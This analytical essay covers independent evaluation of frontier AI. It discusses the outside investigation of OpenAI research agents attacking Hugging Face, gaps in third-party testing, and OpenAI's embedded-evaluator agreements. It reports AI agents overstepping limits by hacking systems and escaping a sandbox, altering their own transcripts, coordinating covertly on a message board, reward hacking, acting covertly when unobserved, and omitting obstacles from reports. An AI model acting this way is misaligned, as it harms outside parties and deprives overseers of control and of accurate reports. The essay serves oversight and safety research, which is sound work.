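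One safeguard for readers is the report's opening statement that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. The statement depends on the investigators' judgement, but they had seen the removed material, and OpenAI could not make them approve a version they thought misleading.

Investigators' self-restraint is harder for readers to detect than a redaction. METR acknowledges in a footnote that its work depends on good relations with AI companies, and that it did not want to discourage them from inviting outsiders after future incidents. These concerns affected some of its drafting, editing and redaction decisions. The investigators also changed some of the draft's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments, but METR says it stands by its substantive claims.

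METR and Redwood's report is unflattering to OpenAI. It describes agents altering their own transcripts and gives an explanation of the attack that OpenAI's own report leaves out. In *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, Forlini (2026) criticised OpenAI's account for omitting the instructions that the agents received. METR and Redwood partly fill this gap. They do not print the instructions either, but they report that the instructions clearly told each agent to use only the intended method. This rules out the simplest excuse for the agents' behaviour, that nobody had told them the rules.

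### What the outsiders could not examine

The agreed questions did not cover OpenAI's safeguards, its handling of the incident or its planned remedies. They also left out how training had produced the behaviour, whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The public has only OpenAI's account of most of these matters.

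Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) drew attention to admissions in that account that the company had missed or failed to act on warning signs. On June 27, a security tool raised an alert, and staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym test whose agents were using an improvised message board. The staff on duty advised that the test did not need to stop. On July 5, after an outage, OpenAI found that agents had taken control of an internal service. It made repairs, but the managers responsible for incidents did not grasp the importance of the message board, and hacking tests resumed on July 7. The agents had a new board the next day. An outside investigator could have asked who knew what, and why they let the tests continue, but METR and Redwood had agreed not to assess such decisions.

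OpenAI also traced the behaviour back to training. It found cases where a model was rewarded for cheating on a task, which makes similar cheating more likely. During one of the training runs used to produce the research model, attempts to probe the surrounding computer systems became more common. This explanation is plausible, but nobody outside OpenAI has tested it.

Hugging Face's logs also cannot confirm OpenAI's claims about remedies. OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. In preliminary experiments, it also found that the instructions and software it uses in its coding product could cut attacks on off-limits systems during ExploitGym to less than 1% of their usual rate. Both claims concern what would have happened under different conditions, so someone would have to run the tests again to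 confirm them.

Events after July 13 were also out of scope, including the most serious compromise of OpenAI's own systems. On July 19, agents gained extensive control over part of the company's research infrastructure and may have exposed some of it to the internet. OpenAI says this activity did not contribute to the attack on Hugging Face.

OpenAI copied the message board for the investigators on July 20, after agents had gained enough control to edit or delete its messages. METR considers it unlikely that the agents changed anything important but could not rule it out, and it had no transcripts from that period to check. The end date in the agreement therefore weakened some of the evidence about earlier events.

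### The critics and the replies

One of the sharpest criticisms came from Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, the organisation that supplied one of the three investigators. In a New York Times article that The Indian Express republished, he said that the outside investigators had covered only a small part of the events, and arguably not the most important part. He thought the compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure was probably better evidence of how serious the incident was and whether OpenAI is fixing the problem.

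Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, objects to the limits on access. She points out that outsiders can inspect nuclear and aviation systems even though their makers also want to protect their intellectual property, and she sees no reason why AI companies should be different. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who now runs the AI Futures Project, complains that OpenAI can run thousands of agents without oversight or a licence.

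An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had invited the researchers and supported publication, and would use what it had learned to better support future investigations. METR and Redwood also defended the arrangement, calling it an excellent precedent. They praised OpenAI for bringing in outsiders while its own inquiry was still running, sharing over a thousand unredacted transcripts, and answering questions at a busy time.

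These replies address the charge of secrecy better than they address Shlegeris's criticism. Openness about one week does not show what an outsider would have found in the next. But three people with six days barely had time to study that one week, and widening the scope without adding time might have made the whole report shallower. The stronger complaint is that OpenAI set both the scope and the original timetable.

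### METR's proposal for future investigations

METR had described a more thorough kind of investigation just before its first visit. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants AI companies to log every incident in which an agent clearly acts against the intentions of its developers or users, and to investigate the worst ones in depth. Independent researchers would lead these investigations or at least review them closely. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* had already documented 44 incidents at major developers, including escapes from test environments and invented results.

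The proposal has two parts. The first is to establish what the agents did and how far they might have gone in other circumstances. The second is to find the cause, including whether particular training runs encouraged the behaviour, and to assess whether the developer's remedies would deal with it. The table compares the access METR asked for with the access it had at OpenAI.

| METR's proposal | The Hugging Face investigation |
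|---|---|
| Run all the models involved and try to reproduce the behaviour | No access to the main model |
| Complete transcripts, or the environments needed to recreate the incident | About 1,300 transcripts, many with small gaps |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Search training data for similar behaviour | Outside the agreed scope |
| Ideally, remove parts of the training data to see how the model's behaviour changes | Outside the agreed scope |
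| Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days on site |

METR accepts that a narrower investigation can come first, to give the public basic facts sooner. The six-day investigation at OpenAI fits that description. It produced a detailed account of what the agents did but could not establish why the models had become inclined to do it.

The full version would require retraining a large model several times, which is expensive, and a company might reasonably refuse to do that for an outsider. Reviewing the developer's own work would cost much less. OpenAI has already searched its training records for cheating and for unauthorised messages between agents. An outside reviewer could read a random sample of those records, check how OpenAI classified them, and see whether the sample supports the reported increases.

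An attempt to reproduce the behaviour would need the research model. OpenAI has withdrawn the model from use but kept copies in restricted storage, so OpenAI could still let an outside group run it in a properly isolated environment.

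## Is there too much overlap today, or too little coverage?

Three detailed accounts of one attack seem excessive when so few people do this kind of work. METR and Redwood's researchers could have spent their six days at OpenAI and about $400,000 in model credits on a model that no outsider had examined. The same objection applies to routine tests. No major developer appears to have complained publicly that outside evaluators duplicate one another's work, but a developer could easily make that case.

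### What overlap costs

Outside testers all need help from the same few people at the developer. GPT-6 Astra had at least nine outside testers, and each needed a working connection to the model and someone to answer questions. If each took three days of one engineer's time, together they would need at least 27 working days, mostly in the weeks before release, when the engineer should also be fixing the problems they find.

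Repeating a test also takes computing power. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic tested its newest model in more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox (an isolated environment). Evaluators seldom publish what such tests cost. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives a list price of $40 per million output tokens, so if each scenario used a million, another group would pay about $72,000 to repeat the test. Developers sometimes give evaluators free credits, but then the developer bears the cost.

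Testing can also delay a release. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) report in *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta* that OpenAI at first limited GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" at the US government's request, to allow time to assess the model's capabilities. OpenAI released it publicly on July 9, 2026. The government had earlier asked Anthropic to restrict access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of concerns about their hacking abilities. Security teams that would use such models to fix their own software are among those who have to wait.

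More testers also means more people with access to sensitive material. OpenAI encrypted its saved copies of Astra and tightened access to them after deciding that the model might reach the company's Critical category for hacking. But a useful outside test may require a version without the usual filters, as UK AISI's did. If each of the nine testers had a 1% chance of leaking something important, the chance of at least one leak would be nearly 9%. Tests can also go wrong. Anthropic disclosed in its September 2026 system card that Mythos 5.1 had exploited a flaw in its sandbox during an outside partner's test and read files outside the sandbox. The company rated the incident low severity.

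Supporters of outside testing accept parts of this argument. UK AISI said early on that it preferred to test what others were not testing. Brundage and colleagues, who want much more auditing, still warn against "excessive third-party review" of every change to a model. They also worry that responsible developers will fall behind if they pay for checks that their rivals avoid.

Adding testers doesn't necessarily lengthen the delay, though. Five evaluators who each need two weeks can work at the same time, so they might delay a release by two weeks rather than ten. The GPT-5.6 delay would probably have happened even with a single tester. Each new tester does take up more of engineers' time and increase the risk of leaks, so these are better arguments against overlap than delay is.

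### A few hundred people

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that probably only a few hundred people worked full time on evaluating the safety of frontier AI from outside the companies developing it. METR had roughly 21 to 50 staff and Apollo 15 to 20. UK AISI reported over 100 technical staff and £66 million in annual funding. Brundage and colleagues gave no headcount or budget for CAISI, but said it had substantially fewer resources than UK AISI. These figures were approximate, and some of the organisations may have grown since.

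According to Brundage and colleagues, the evaluators rarely got more than a few weeks with a model and often got only days, whereas certifying an aircraft takes months. They also had far less computing power and fewer specialised tools than the developers' own teams.

The pace of releases makes this harder. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists releases by Anthropic, Google, Alibaba and OpenAI between November 9 and 18. That makes seven new models if Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which differ only in their safeguards, count as one. UK AISI's early estimate was that a light automated round of testing takes one to two weeks, so a single team would need seven to 14 weeks to give all seven models one round. Automation has probably shortened the work since then, and several teams can share it. Even so, the next models may well arrive before anyone has tested these thoroughly.

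International cooperation adds less capacity than one might expect. Adan and colleagues found that Singapore and the UK, two of the network's ten members, led the 2025 exercise on AI agents and did most of the testing and analysis.

The scarcity of evaluators' time strengthens the case against duplication, but evaluators also lose time for reasons unrelated to overlap. Brundage and colleagues describe bugs in developers' interfaces that appear only after hours of testing, and severe limits on how quickly testers can send requests. Developers sometimes update a model halfway through an evaluation, which can make the earlier results useless. Stable model versions and higher request limits would give evaluators more time without dropping any tests.

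### Which risks have an outside tester?

The table shows which outside testers examined recent models from five developers. It covers hacking (cyber), biology, loss of control, safeguards, and each developer's own security and governance. Loss of control means that no one can stop or correct an AI system, so that row includes tests for deception and sabotage.

The OpenAI column covers GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) followed on November 17 and may credit different testers. The Anthropic column relies on Help Net Security, and the columns for Google and for xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, rely on Brundage and colleagues' account from January 2026. Moonshot AI is the Chinese company that makes Kimi K3. "None identified" means these sources do not connect a named outside tester with that risk, though someone may still have tested for it.

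| Risk area | OpenAI (GPT-6 Astra) | Anthropic (Mythos 5.2) | Google | xAI | Moonshot AI (Kimi K3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | Irregular; UK AISI | None identified | None identified | None identified | UK AISI and CAISI, jointly |
| Biology | SecureBio | None identified | None identified | None identified | None identified |
| Loss of control | Apollo; UK AISI | METR; UK AISI; Frontier Design | None identified | None identified | None identified |
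| Safeguards | Gray Swan; SecureBio; four unnamed organisations | None identified | None identified | None identified | None identified |
| Security and governance practice | METR and Redwood, jointly | None identified | None identified | None identified | None identified |

Of the 25 cells, 18 have no identified tester, one has a single tester and six have more than one. In two of those six, the testers worked jointly, so only four cells show separate checks of the same risk. Three of those four are OpenAI's and one is Anthropic's.

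The Anthropic cell is partly guesswork. Help Net Security mentions METR, UK AISI and Frontier Design alongside Anthropic's assessment of unsafe behaviour, but does not specify what each of them tested. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of Anthropic's system card, Mowshowitz (2026) lists METR's report on the model's capabilities close to Anthropic's assessment of the model's autonomy risks. UK AISI or Frontier Design may have tested hacking or biology instead, which would belong in a different cell.

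Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, and an unnamed security firm also tried using Mythos 5.2 to find bugs. Mozilla said the new model roughly doubled its predecessor's results. The table leaves out both organisations because they were using the model to find bugs in software. Their results are still good evidence of what the model can do, since an attacker needs much the same skill.

### How many of the gaps are real?

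The 18 cells without an identified tester overstate the gaps, because undisclosed tests cannot be counted. Brundage and colleagues note that Google frequently mentions outside assessments but does not name the assessors. It is often unclear whether those assessors are allowed to discuss their work or how thorough it was. Anthropic's full system card may also credit testers whom a news report leaves out.

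Apollo Research states in *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (May 2026), a policy post, that it has worked with "all frontier AI labs" on tests before release. If that includes Google and xAI, they have had outside tests for deception, and two of the cells are wrong. Apollo doesn't define "frontier" in the post, so it is unclear whether xAI counts.

The evidence of a gap is stronger for some companies than for others. Brundage and colleagues say that OpenAI and Anthropic have lasting relationships with outside evaluators, and that xAI, Meta and the French company Mistral are less consistent. They knew of no outside test of a Chinese model before its release. Chinese rules on sending data abroad and American controls on sharing AI technology can hinder such tests, as can language barriers and political mistrust. The British and American test of Kimi K3 shows that foreign institutes can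 examine a Chinese model, but the published result covered only its hacking ability.

Security and governance is one of the three emptiest rows, along with biology and safeguards, and its only entry, METR and Redwood's review of OpenAI's monitoring, did not come from a system card. Some leading developers hire ordinary security auditors, who check access controls and try to break into company networks, for example. Brundage and colleagues considered these audits well established, but audits of AI-specific risks, such as model theft, much less developed. They knew of no explicit outside assessment of any developer's safety culture.

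METR's assessment of four developers' internal models in early 2026 narrows the gap somewhat. It is not in the table because it was not about these particular releases.

It partly makes sense to test some systems more than others. According to Brundage and colleagues, evaluators choose their work partly by how dangerous a system might be and how much they expect to learn from testing it. Testing Astra's hacking ability is more urgent than testing that of a much weaker model. But a weaker model with poor safeguards could do more harm than a stronger one with good safeguards, and someone has to test both to know which is more dangerous.

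### Would less overlap fill the gaps?

Most of the overlapping evaluations at OpenAI used different methods, and SecureBio's rerun of the virology questions came closest to a replication. The jailbreak testing is the most likely to have involved wasted effort, because some of the four unnamed organisations may have tried the same attacks. OpenAI has not published enough to show how much their findings overlapped.

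The gaps in coverage have more to do with access and specialised skills than with overlap elsewhere, so removing every repeated test from the table might not fill any of its empty cells. If OpenAI had cancelled SecureBio's second run of the virology questions, SecureBio's biologists could have spent the time on another company's model, provided that company let them in. They could not have audited xAI's security, which takes different skills. A developer that doesn't want outside testers before release won't accept them just because OpenAI has fewer.

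The argument that overlap is wasteful is stronger where several groups run similar tests with the same shallow access. Apollo Research argues that tests for loss of control increasingly need white-box access, which lets the evaluator see and sometimes change what happens inside a model. Its main concern is evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from real use.

Apollo and OpenAI edited o3's written reasoning to measure how much suspecting a test changed its behavior. Removing passages about possibly being in a test raised the rate of covert actions from 13.2% to 24.2%, and inserting such passages lowered it from 24.5% to 18.6%. A test that left the reasoning unedited would therefore have underestimated how often o3 acts covertly when it does not suspect a test.

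Reading a model's reasoning does not fully solve this, because a model can recognise a test without writing that down. Anthropic examined the internals of an earlier model, Mythos Preview, and found signs of unwritten evaluation awareness in 6.5% of cases, compared with 0.8% for written awareness. An outside evaluator with ordinary access could have found only the written awareness, and only if Anthropic had shared the model's private reasoning.

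Apollo wants outside evaluators to have the same kinds of access as the developer's own testers, including any tools that make a model treat a test as real. It wrote the post with AVERI, the auditing research institute where Brundage works, and both would benefit if companies accepted the argument. The measurements are harder to dismiss because OpenAI took part in one and Anthropic made the other. Deeper access would expose more of a developer's secrets, so there is reason to limit it to a few evaluators with strong security rather than give it to everyone who now has basic access. Someone worried about waste could support having fewer evaluators with deeper access.

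### New versions of tested models

It can also be a mistake to skip outside tests of an updated model because outsiders have already examined an earlier version, as Anthropic's sandbox test shows. Most of the test's scenarios were impossible to solve without escaping the sandbox, so an honest model had to give up. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5 used files or passwords from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. Version 5.2 came out only about ten weeks after 5.1, but an evaluator who relied on the 5.1 result would have overestimated the rate for 5.2 about sevenfold.

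That improvement needs an outside check. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 both flagged possible tests more often than any other recent Claude model, which Anthropic admits makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. Some of the fall from 21% to 3.1% might therefore come from better recognition of tests. An outsider who reran the 1,800 scenarios would probably get a similar number and learn little about this. They would have a much better chance of finding out if they could suppress the model's recognition of tests, as Anthropic has done with some earlier models.

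Updates can also make a model worse. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra 75 days after GPT-6 Astra. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's summary, which describes similar results on most tests of the model's conduct. But the new model was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work, and it showed more signs of evaluation awareness. OpenAI also had to adjust what the model would refuse after seeing its resistance to jailbreaks decline. Outside tests of the original September model would not have revealed any of this.

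Repeating every test after every small update would still be excessive. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI has criteria for deciding when a new model is "similarly safe" to an earlier one, and Brundage and colleagues expect other purposes to need similar criteria. They also recommend more automated checks for changes. One early tool, stampr-AI, checks for signs that the model behind a developer's public interface has changed. Evaluators can use such a tool to find out when an old result may no longer apply without the developer's help, though it can't show whether the change is dangerous.

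### Evaluators on the need for evaluation

Much of the evidence that coverage is thin comes from people who would gain from more coverage. *Frontier AI Auditing* has staff of METR, Apollo, Transluce and AVERI among its authors, along with others from UL Solutions, a product-testing company, and the AI Underwriting Company. The paper relies on its authors' own experience where published sources were lacking. It also states that most of them do not necessarily endorse every claim in it.

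Still, other sources support the paper's main complaints. For example, OpenAI itself described outside tests of Astra that were short or unfinished, and Transformer reported that UK AISI's test of GPT-5.5 was incomplete. The paper's complaint about narrow scope is a little out of date, because METR and Redwood have since examined OpenAI's internal monitoring, though that was only one system at one company.

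I therefore think too little coverage is the bigger problem, and that overlap is wasteful mainly in particular practices, such as uncoordinated jailbreak testing and repeated simulations with shallow access. The evidence for a shortage does not by itself justify the paper's preferred remedy, a largely private auditing industry under public supervision. Governments could also expand their own institutes, although Brundage and colleagues doubt that they can hire enough specialists or keep up with the technology.

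Some extra checks require almost no work from the developer. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from a centre at the Norwegian research institute Simula, compares that card with four earlier ones from Anthropic and with cards from OpenAI and Google. The reviewers assessed how transparent and verifiable the documents were, so they did not need to test a model or see confidential information. A review like this can show that a card doesn't say who tested for a risk, but it can't make up for a missing test.

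A shortage of evaluators can also weaken legal requirements. The EU's code requires companies that sign it to get independent outside evaluations, but only as far as they can find qualified evaluators. If all of them are busy, a developer may be able to release a model without an outside evaluation and still comply.

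## How do evaluators divide the work?

How evaluators divide the work matters more when there are too few of them. They can divide it by risk area, by stage of a model's development, by depth of access, or by role, with one party testing and another reviewing. Most real arrangements combine these methods.

### By risk, stage, access or role

Dividing the work by risk area lets specialists test what they know best. Apollo tested OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, for scheming, in which a model secretly pursues aims its developers did not intend. METR tested how well the model worked on its own, including on AI research. OpenAI describes this split in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, through which companies report their safety practices.

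Evaluators who specialise can miss a danger that falls between two specialities. For example, a model that hid sabotage during a week of independent work would combine both risks tested in o1. A short scheming test might end before the sabotage began, and a test of long tasks might record only whether the model finished. The flaws that CAISI combined in ChatGPT Agent were also a danger of this kind.

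Evaluators can also divide the work by stage of development. UK AISI tested a pre-release version of Astra, while METR has agreed to study one of OpenAI's training runs. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for starting early. Outsiders have often tested only the final checkpoint, the last version saved before release. Apollo argues that such tests could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier. A model can also do harm inside the company long before release, such as by corrupting the training of its successor.

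When evaluators divide the work by stage of development, they can miss what changes between stages. An evaluator who studies a model during training can't vouch for it after further training or new safeguards. One who sees only the finished model may find bad behaviour but be unable to trace it to the rewards that caused it.

Evaluators can divide the work by depth of access, with a few seeing a company's internal records while others test its public products. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that some investigations need long on-site work with sensitive systems, while others mainly test released or nearly released models, or review public documents. Dividing the work this way means fewer people handle secrets, but evaluators without internal access can't check the work of those who have it. If METR misread a training record, a university group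 with ordinary access to the model would probably never notice.

When evaluators divide work by role, one party runs a test and another reviews it. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, uses the term "confirmation" when an outsider examines how the developer carried out its assessment and whether the evidence supports the conclusion. It uses "robustness assessment" when the outsider applies its own methods. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) similarly allows outside assessments either to confirm the company's claims or to provide additional evidence about them.

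A reviewer can point out that a test is missing, but can't know what it would have found.

### OpenAI's agreements of November 2026

On November 16, 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with four embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer with access to its internal systems, records or staff. The four are Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Goodfire is a research company that specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside an AI model as it works. All four agreements concern alignment, which is whether a model does what its developers intend, and the safeguards that apply during training and internal use.

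| Evaluator | Question | Access | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | Could models secretly work against their developers, and would OpenAI detect it? | Selected public and unreleased models, saved versions from training, training and test data, monitoring records, approved staff | Four months, with six people |
| METR | What misaligned behaviour appears in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including behaviour that OpenAI missed? | Saved versions of the model, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Not stated |
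| Transluce | How good and how complete are OpenAI's own alignment tests? | A handful of models with their private reasoning, selected tests, transcripts, safety documents | Six weeks from early December, with about eight more planned for early 2027 |
| Goodfire | What do a model's internals reveal during training, and how can OpenAI correct unwanted behaviour? | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Not stated |

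Apollo's plan is the broadest. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) is about subversion, meaning attempts by a model to undermine the measures that keep it, or its successors, aligned and under control. Apollo will assess four claims: that training did not encourage subversion, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Apollo's plan for two public reports, one on training and one on the other three claims.

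To judge the claim about training, Apollo needs to see what OpenAI rewarded. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many answers or actions, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo will receive results from such training, including the rewards and any available reasoning, and can question versions of the model saved during training. Apollo could then check whether hiding a mistake received a higher score than admitting it, and whether hiding became more common as training went on.

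METR will examine a single reinforcement learning run, OpenAI's largest so far, but will look for any kind of misaligned behaviour. Within the agreed access, it sets its own priorities and can change its searches and experiments as it learns more. This freedom would have helped the investigators of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the assessment is narrower than the broad survey of misalignment METR had proposed in October. METR and OpenAI have also provisionally agreed on a second assessment, which would cover OpenAI's monitoring, but they had not settled its scope by the time of OpenAI's announcement.

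*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot in which Transluce will mostly review OpenAI's tests. It will judge whether they capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. Transluce can also try some of its own tests on the available models, at least one of which OpenAI uses only internally. It may ask for more access during the pilot, and will publish what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. Transluce accepts no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs.

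Goodfire's task is the least like an outside check. It will help OpenAI monitor training runs and correct unwanted behaviour. Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, although it will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The work could make OpenAI's models safer, but it does not provide a fourth independent opinion.

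### Where the four meet

Apollo and METR are likely to overlap most, because both will study training. METR will look for bad behaviour in general, while Apollo will look at whether the rewards encouraged subversion. If METR finds that a model often hid its mistakes, but Apollo finds no reward for hiding them, then either Apollo has missed a reward or the behaviour has another cause. The two teams would then know which records to read next.

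Apollo's work is also relevant to Transluce's. If Apollo provokes subversion that OpenAI's tests failed to detect, Transluce will have a concrete example of a gap in those tests. However, Transluce's six weeks from early December end in mid-January, and Apollo's four months cannot end before mid-March. Transluce could use Apollo's results in its follow-up assessment if the two groups are allowed to share them by then.

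Goodfire could help assess Apollo's claim about detectable reasoning, because interpretability might reveal things that a model does not write down, such as Mythos Preview's awareness of tests. METR's proposed second assessment would also assess the claim, by testing the monitors.

These are good opportunities to check findings against each other, but all four evaluators rely on OpenAI for models and records. If its logs left out part of a training run, every evaluator who used them could reach the same wrong conclusion. The evaluators could look for a second record to check the logs against, as METR and Redwood did with the agents' message board.

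None of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which Mowshowitz regards as the primary job of an embedded evaluator. Checking that a monitor works doesn't show whether staff stop a test when the monitor raises an alarm. In June, for instance, OpenAI's staff let the ExploitGym test continue. An evaluator of OpenAI's commitments would ask what the company's rules required at that point and whether anyone followed them.

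Transluce's follow-up should come closest to checking whether a developer keeps its written commitments, because OpenAI intends to explain how test results influence its release decisions. A proper check would be an audit that compares those commitments with internal records and interviews. MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes an Illinois law that will require the largest frontier developers to commission independent compliance audits, but only from 2028.

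The four agreements also cover neither protection against model theft nor misuse by customers, such as getting help with hacking or biological weapons. Irregular, SecureBio and others already test for misuse, but few outsiders seem to examine protection against theft at any developer, so that omission is more worrying.

### The promise of employee-like access

In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators employee-like access to internal systems. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* reports that many safety researchers think the agreements fall far short. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, points out that none of the evaluators have access to Slack, where OpenAI's staff message one another. She also thinks only two of the four groups are allowed to talk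 to employees. Apollo must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone the company hasn't approved in advance.

Even Transluce, which accepted the terms, describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's. Tomek Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack until OpenAI fired him. He called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to abandon quietly. OpenAI also fired two other safety researchers, who were similarly critical. Mowshowitz notes that the ostensible reason for the firings was improper sharing of information during outside safety work, and fears that the firings will make remaining employees less willing to speak openly to evaluators.

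Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI can set very different terms for each evaluator. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, but the terms do differ. The article contrasts these terms with METR's October proposal, under which evaluators would ideally have the same access to code and computing systems as an employee studying similar questions.

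Some of the variation in access makes sense. Transluce, for example, doesn't need the training code to judge whether a set of tests covers deception. But the more the terms of access vary, the harder it is for outsiders to tell whether a company set a limit because the evaluator didn't need more access or because the company wanted to protect itself.

OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no established standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, chosen because they matter to key safety claims. Evaluators can ask to meet employees who are not on the approved list, and can request official statements about what they have learned informally.

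This is a reasonable defence of a first trial, but it does not show that OpenAI has kept Altman's promise. Restricting evaluators to agreed records matters most for problems nobody knew to ask about. They will tend to find the kinds of failure the agreement anticipated, whereas an employee might see a colleague's worried message on Slack and follow it up.

The disagreement became public again in early December. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that, according to Apollo, OpenAI had narrowed the project. According to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026), Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote that OpenAI had understood the whole evaluation to cover one part of a model's training. Researchers at Nightingale predicted that Apollo would probably have to report that it could not reach a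 conclusion.

Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the access OpenAI initially planned to give. He said the evaluators had access to the company's largest training run, its transcripts and monitors, and contact with staff, and that Apollo could request more. Neither side has publicly identified a specific request that OpenAI refused, so it is hard to tell who is right.

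The outcome will affect how well the four agreements complement each other. If Apollo gets only the reinforcement learning run, it will study much the same material as METR, and nobody will be in a good position to check the claim that models have not attempted subversion during internal use.

### One evaluator at four companies

For its *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May 2026, METR alone examined the internal models of four developers in a single exercise, whereas OpenAI's agreements bring four evaluators with four questions into one company.

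Companies are easier to compare when a single evaluator tests all of them, because it can use the same definitions and scoring for each. If Apollo found little subversion at OpenAI and a different evaluator found a lot at Google, the difference could come from the models or from the tests. A single evaluator can also see whether a problem is widespread. An evaluator who worked with only one company could easily have thought that some of the incidents METR documented were peculiar to that company.

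However, a single evaluator's mistakes can affect every result. If METR's method misses a certain kind of deception, METR will miss it at all four companies, and the consistent results may look reassuring. Unequal access can also distort the comparison, because METR can find more incidents at a company that shares more of its records. An evaluator should therefore report how many records it examined at each company as well as how many incidents it found.

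The two designs work well together. One evaluator could ask every company the same few questions, and specialists could then investigate whatever looked unusual at a particular company. METR is probably too small to do both jobs.

### What the coordinating bodies produce

Government institutes coordinate through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which has ten members and ran the 2025 tests of AI agents. It organizes joint exercises and produces guidance on comparing results. A small institute can contribute a task in its own language without having to run every model itself. The exercises improve methods but give no member lasting responsibility for a particular risk.

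Private and non-profit evaluators have the AI Evaluator Forum, whose AEF-1 standard sets minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations. Transluce will use the standard to document the conditions it worked under at OpenAI. If other evaluators do the same, readers will be able to compare those conditions. But evaluators who meet the standard could still all spend their time on the same risk.

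The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, suggests in its reports on risk assessment that developers involve outside evaluators when, and as deeply as, is most likely to produce useful results. That depends on the model, its use, the risk and the evaluators' qualifications. The developer is often the only party with enough information to make that choice before release. But it may also have reasons to keep outsiders away from its weakest area, so this approach works better if someone else can propose questions and the developer has to explain any refusal.

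Working agreements between two institutes are narrower but can lead directly to tests. The British and American governments signed one in April 2024, and their institutes tested two models together later that year. Each institute also has a voluntary agreement with OpenAI. Work under the OpenAI agreements has included testing safeguards against biological misuse and the security of whole products.

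Joint testing saves a developer from answering the same questions twice, but it gives the public one result instead of two. Institutes could keep some of the benefit of a second check by sharing the model connection and technical support but scoring the model's answers separately.

### Proposals for a better division

Some proposals would give one body a role at several companies. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett suggested in 2023 that a single auditor could test the models of a group of developers. If any model failed, every developer in the group would pause certain work. This would give test results consequences, but a false alarm about one company's model could halt that work at all of them, so the group would need a quick second check before or during a pause.

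Lara Thurnherr and colleagues asked in 2025 who should develop which evaluations. They compared four approaches: governments could lead the work, collaborate with contractors, fund outside groups through grants, or leave it to AI companies. Their framework has nine criteria and two steps. The first step is to find the candidates capable of developing a test, and the second is to choose the suitable ones. For example, a government agency might be the only suitable developer of a test that uses classified information about weapons. An AI company may know best how to examine its own training, but it has a conflict of interest when it designs a test it must pass.

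Writing a test and running it can be separate jobs. A government could write confidential questions, and an outside evaluator could run them on several companies' models. In a pilot at Google, the company cannot see the evaluator's test prompts, according to three Google DeepMind employees quoted by MINT Lab. They expect this to matter most for cybersecurity tests and government evaluations. If the questions stay secret, the evaluator can reuse them without worrying that the first company will train its next model on them.

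UK AISI and the EU AI Office could tell each other which tests they plan, agree to cover different risks, or run tests jointly. Closer cooperation saves more effort but makes each body more dependent on the other's judgement. Sharing plans takes little effort, and each body would at least know when a second test was deliberate.

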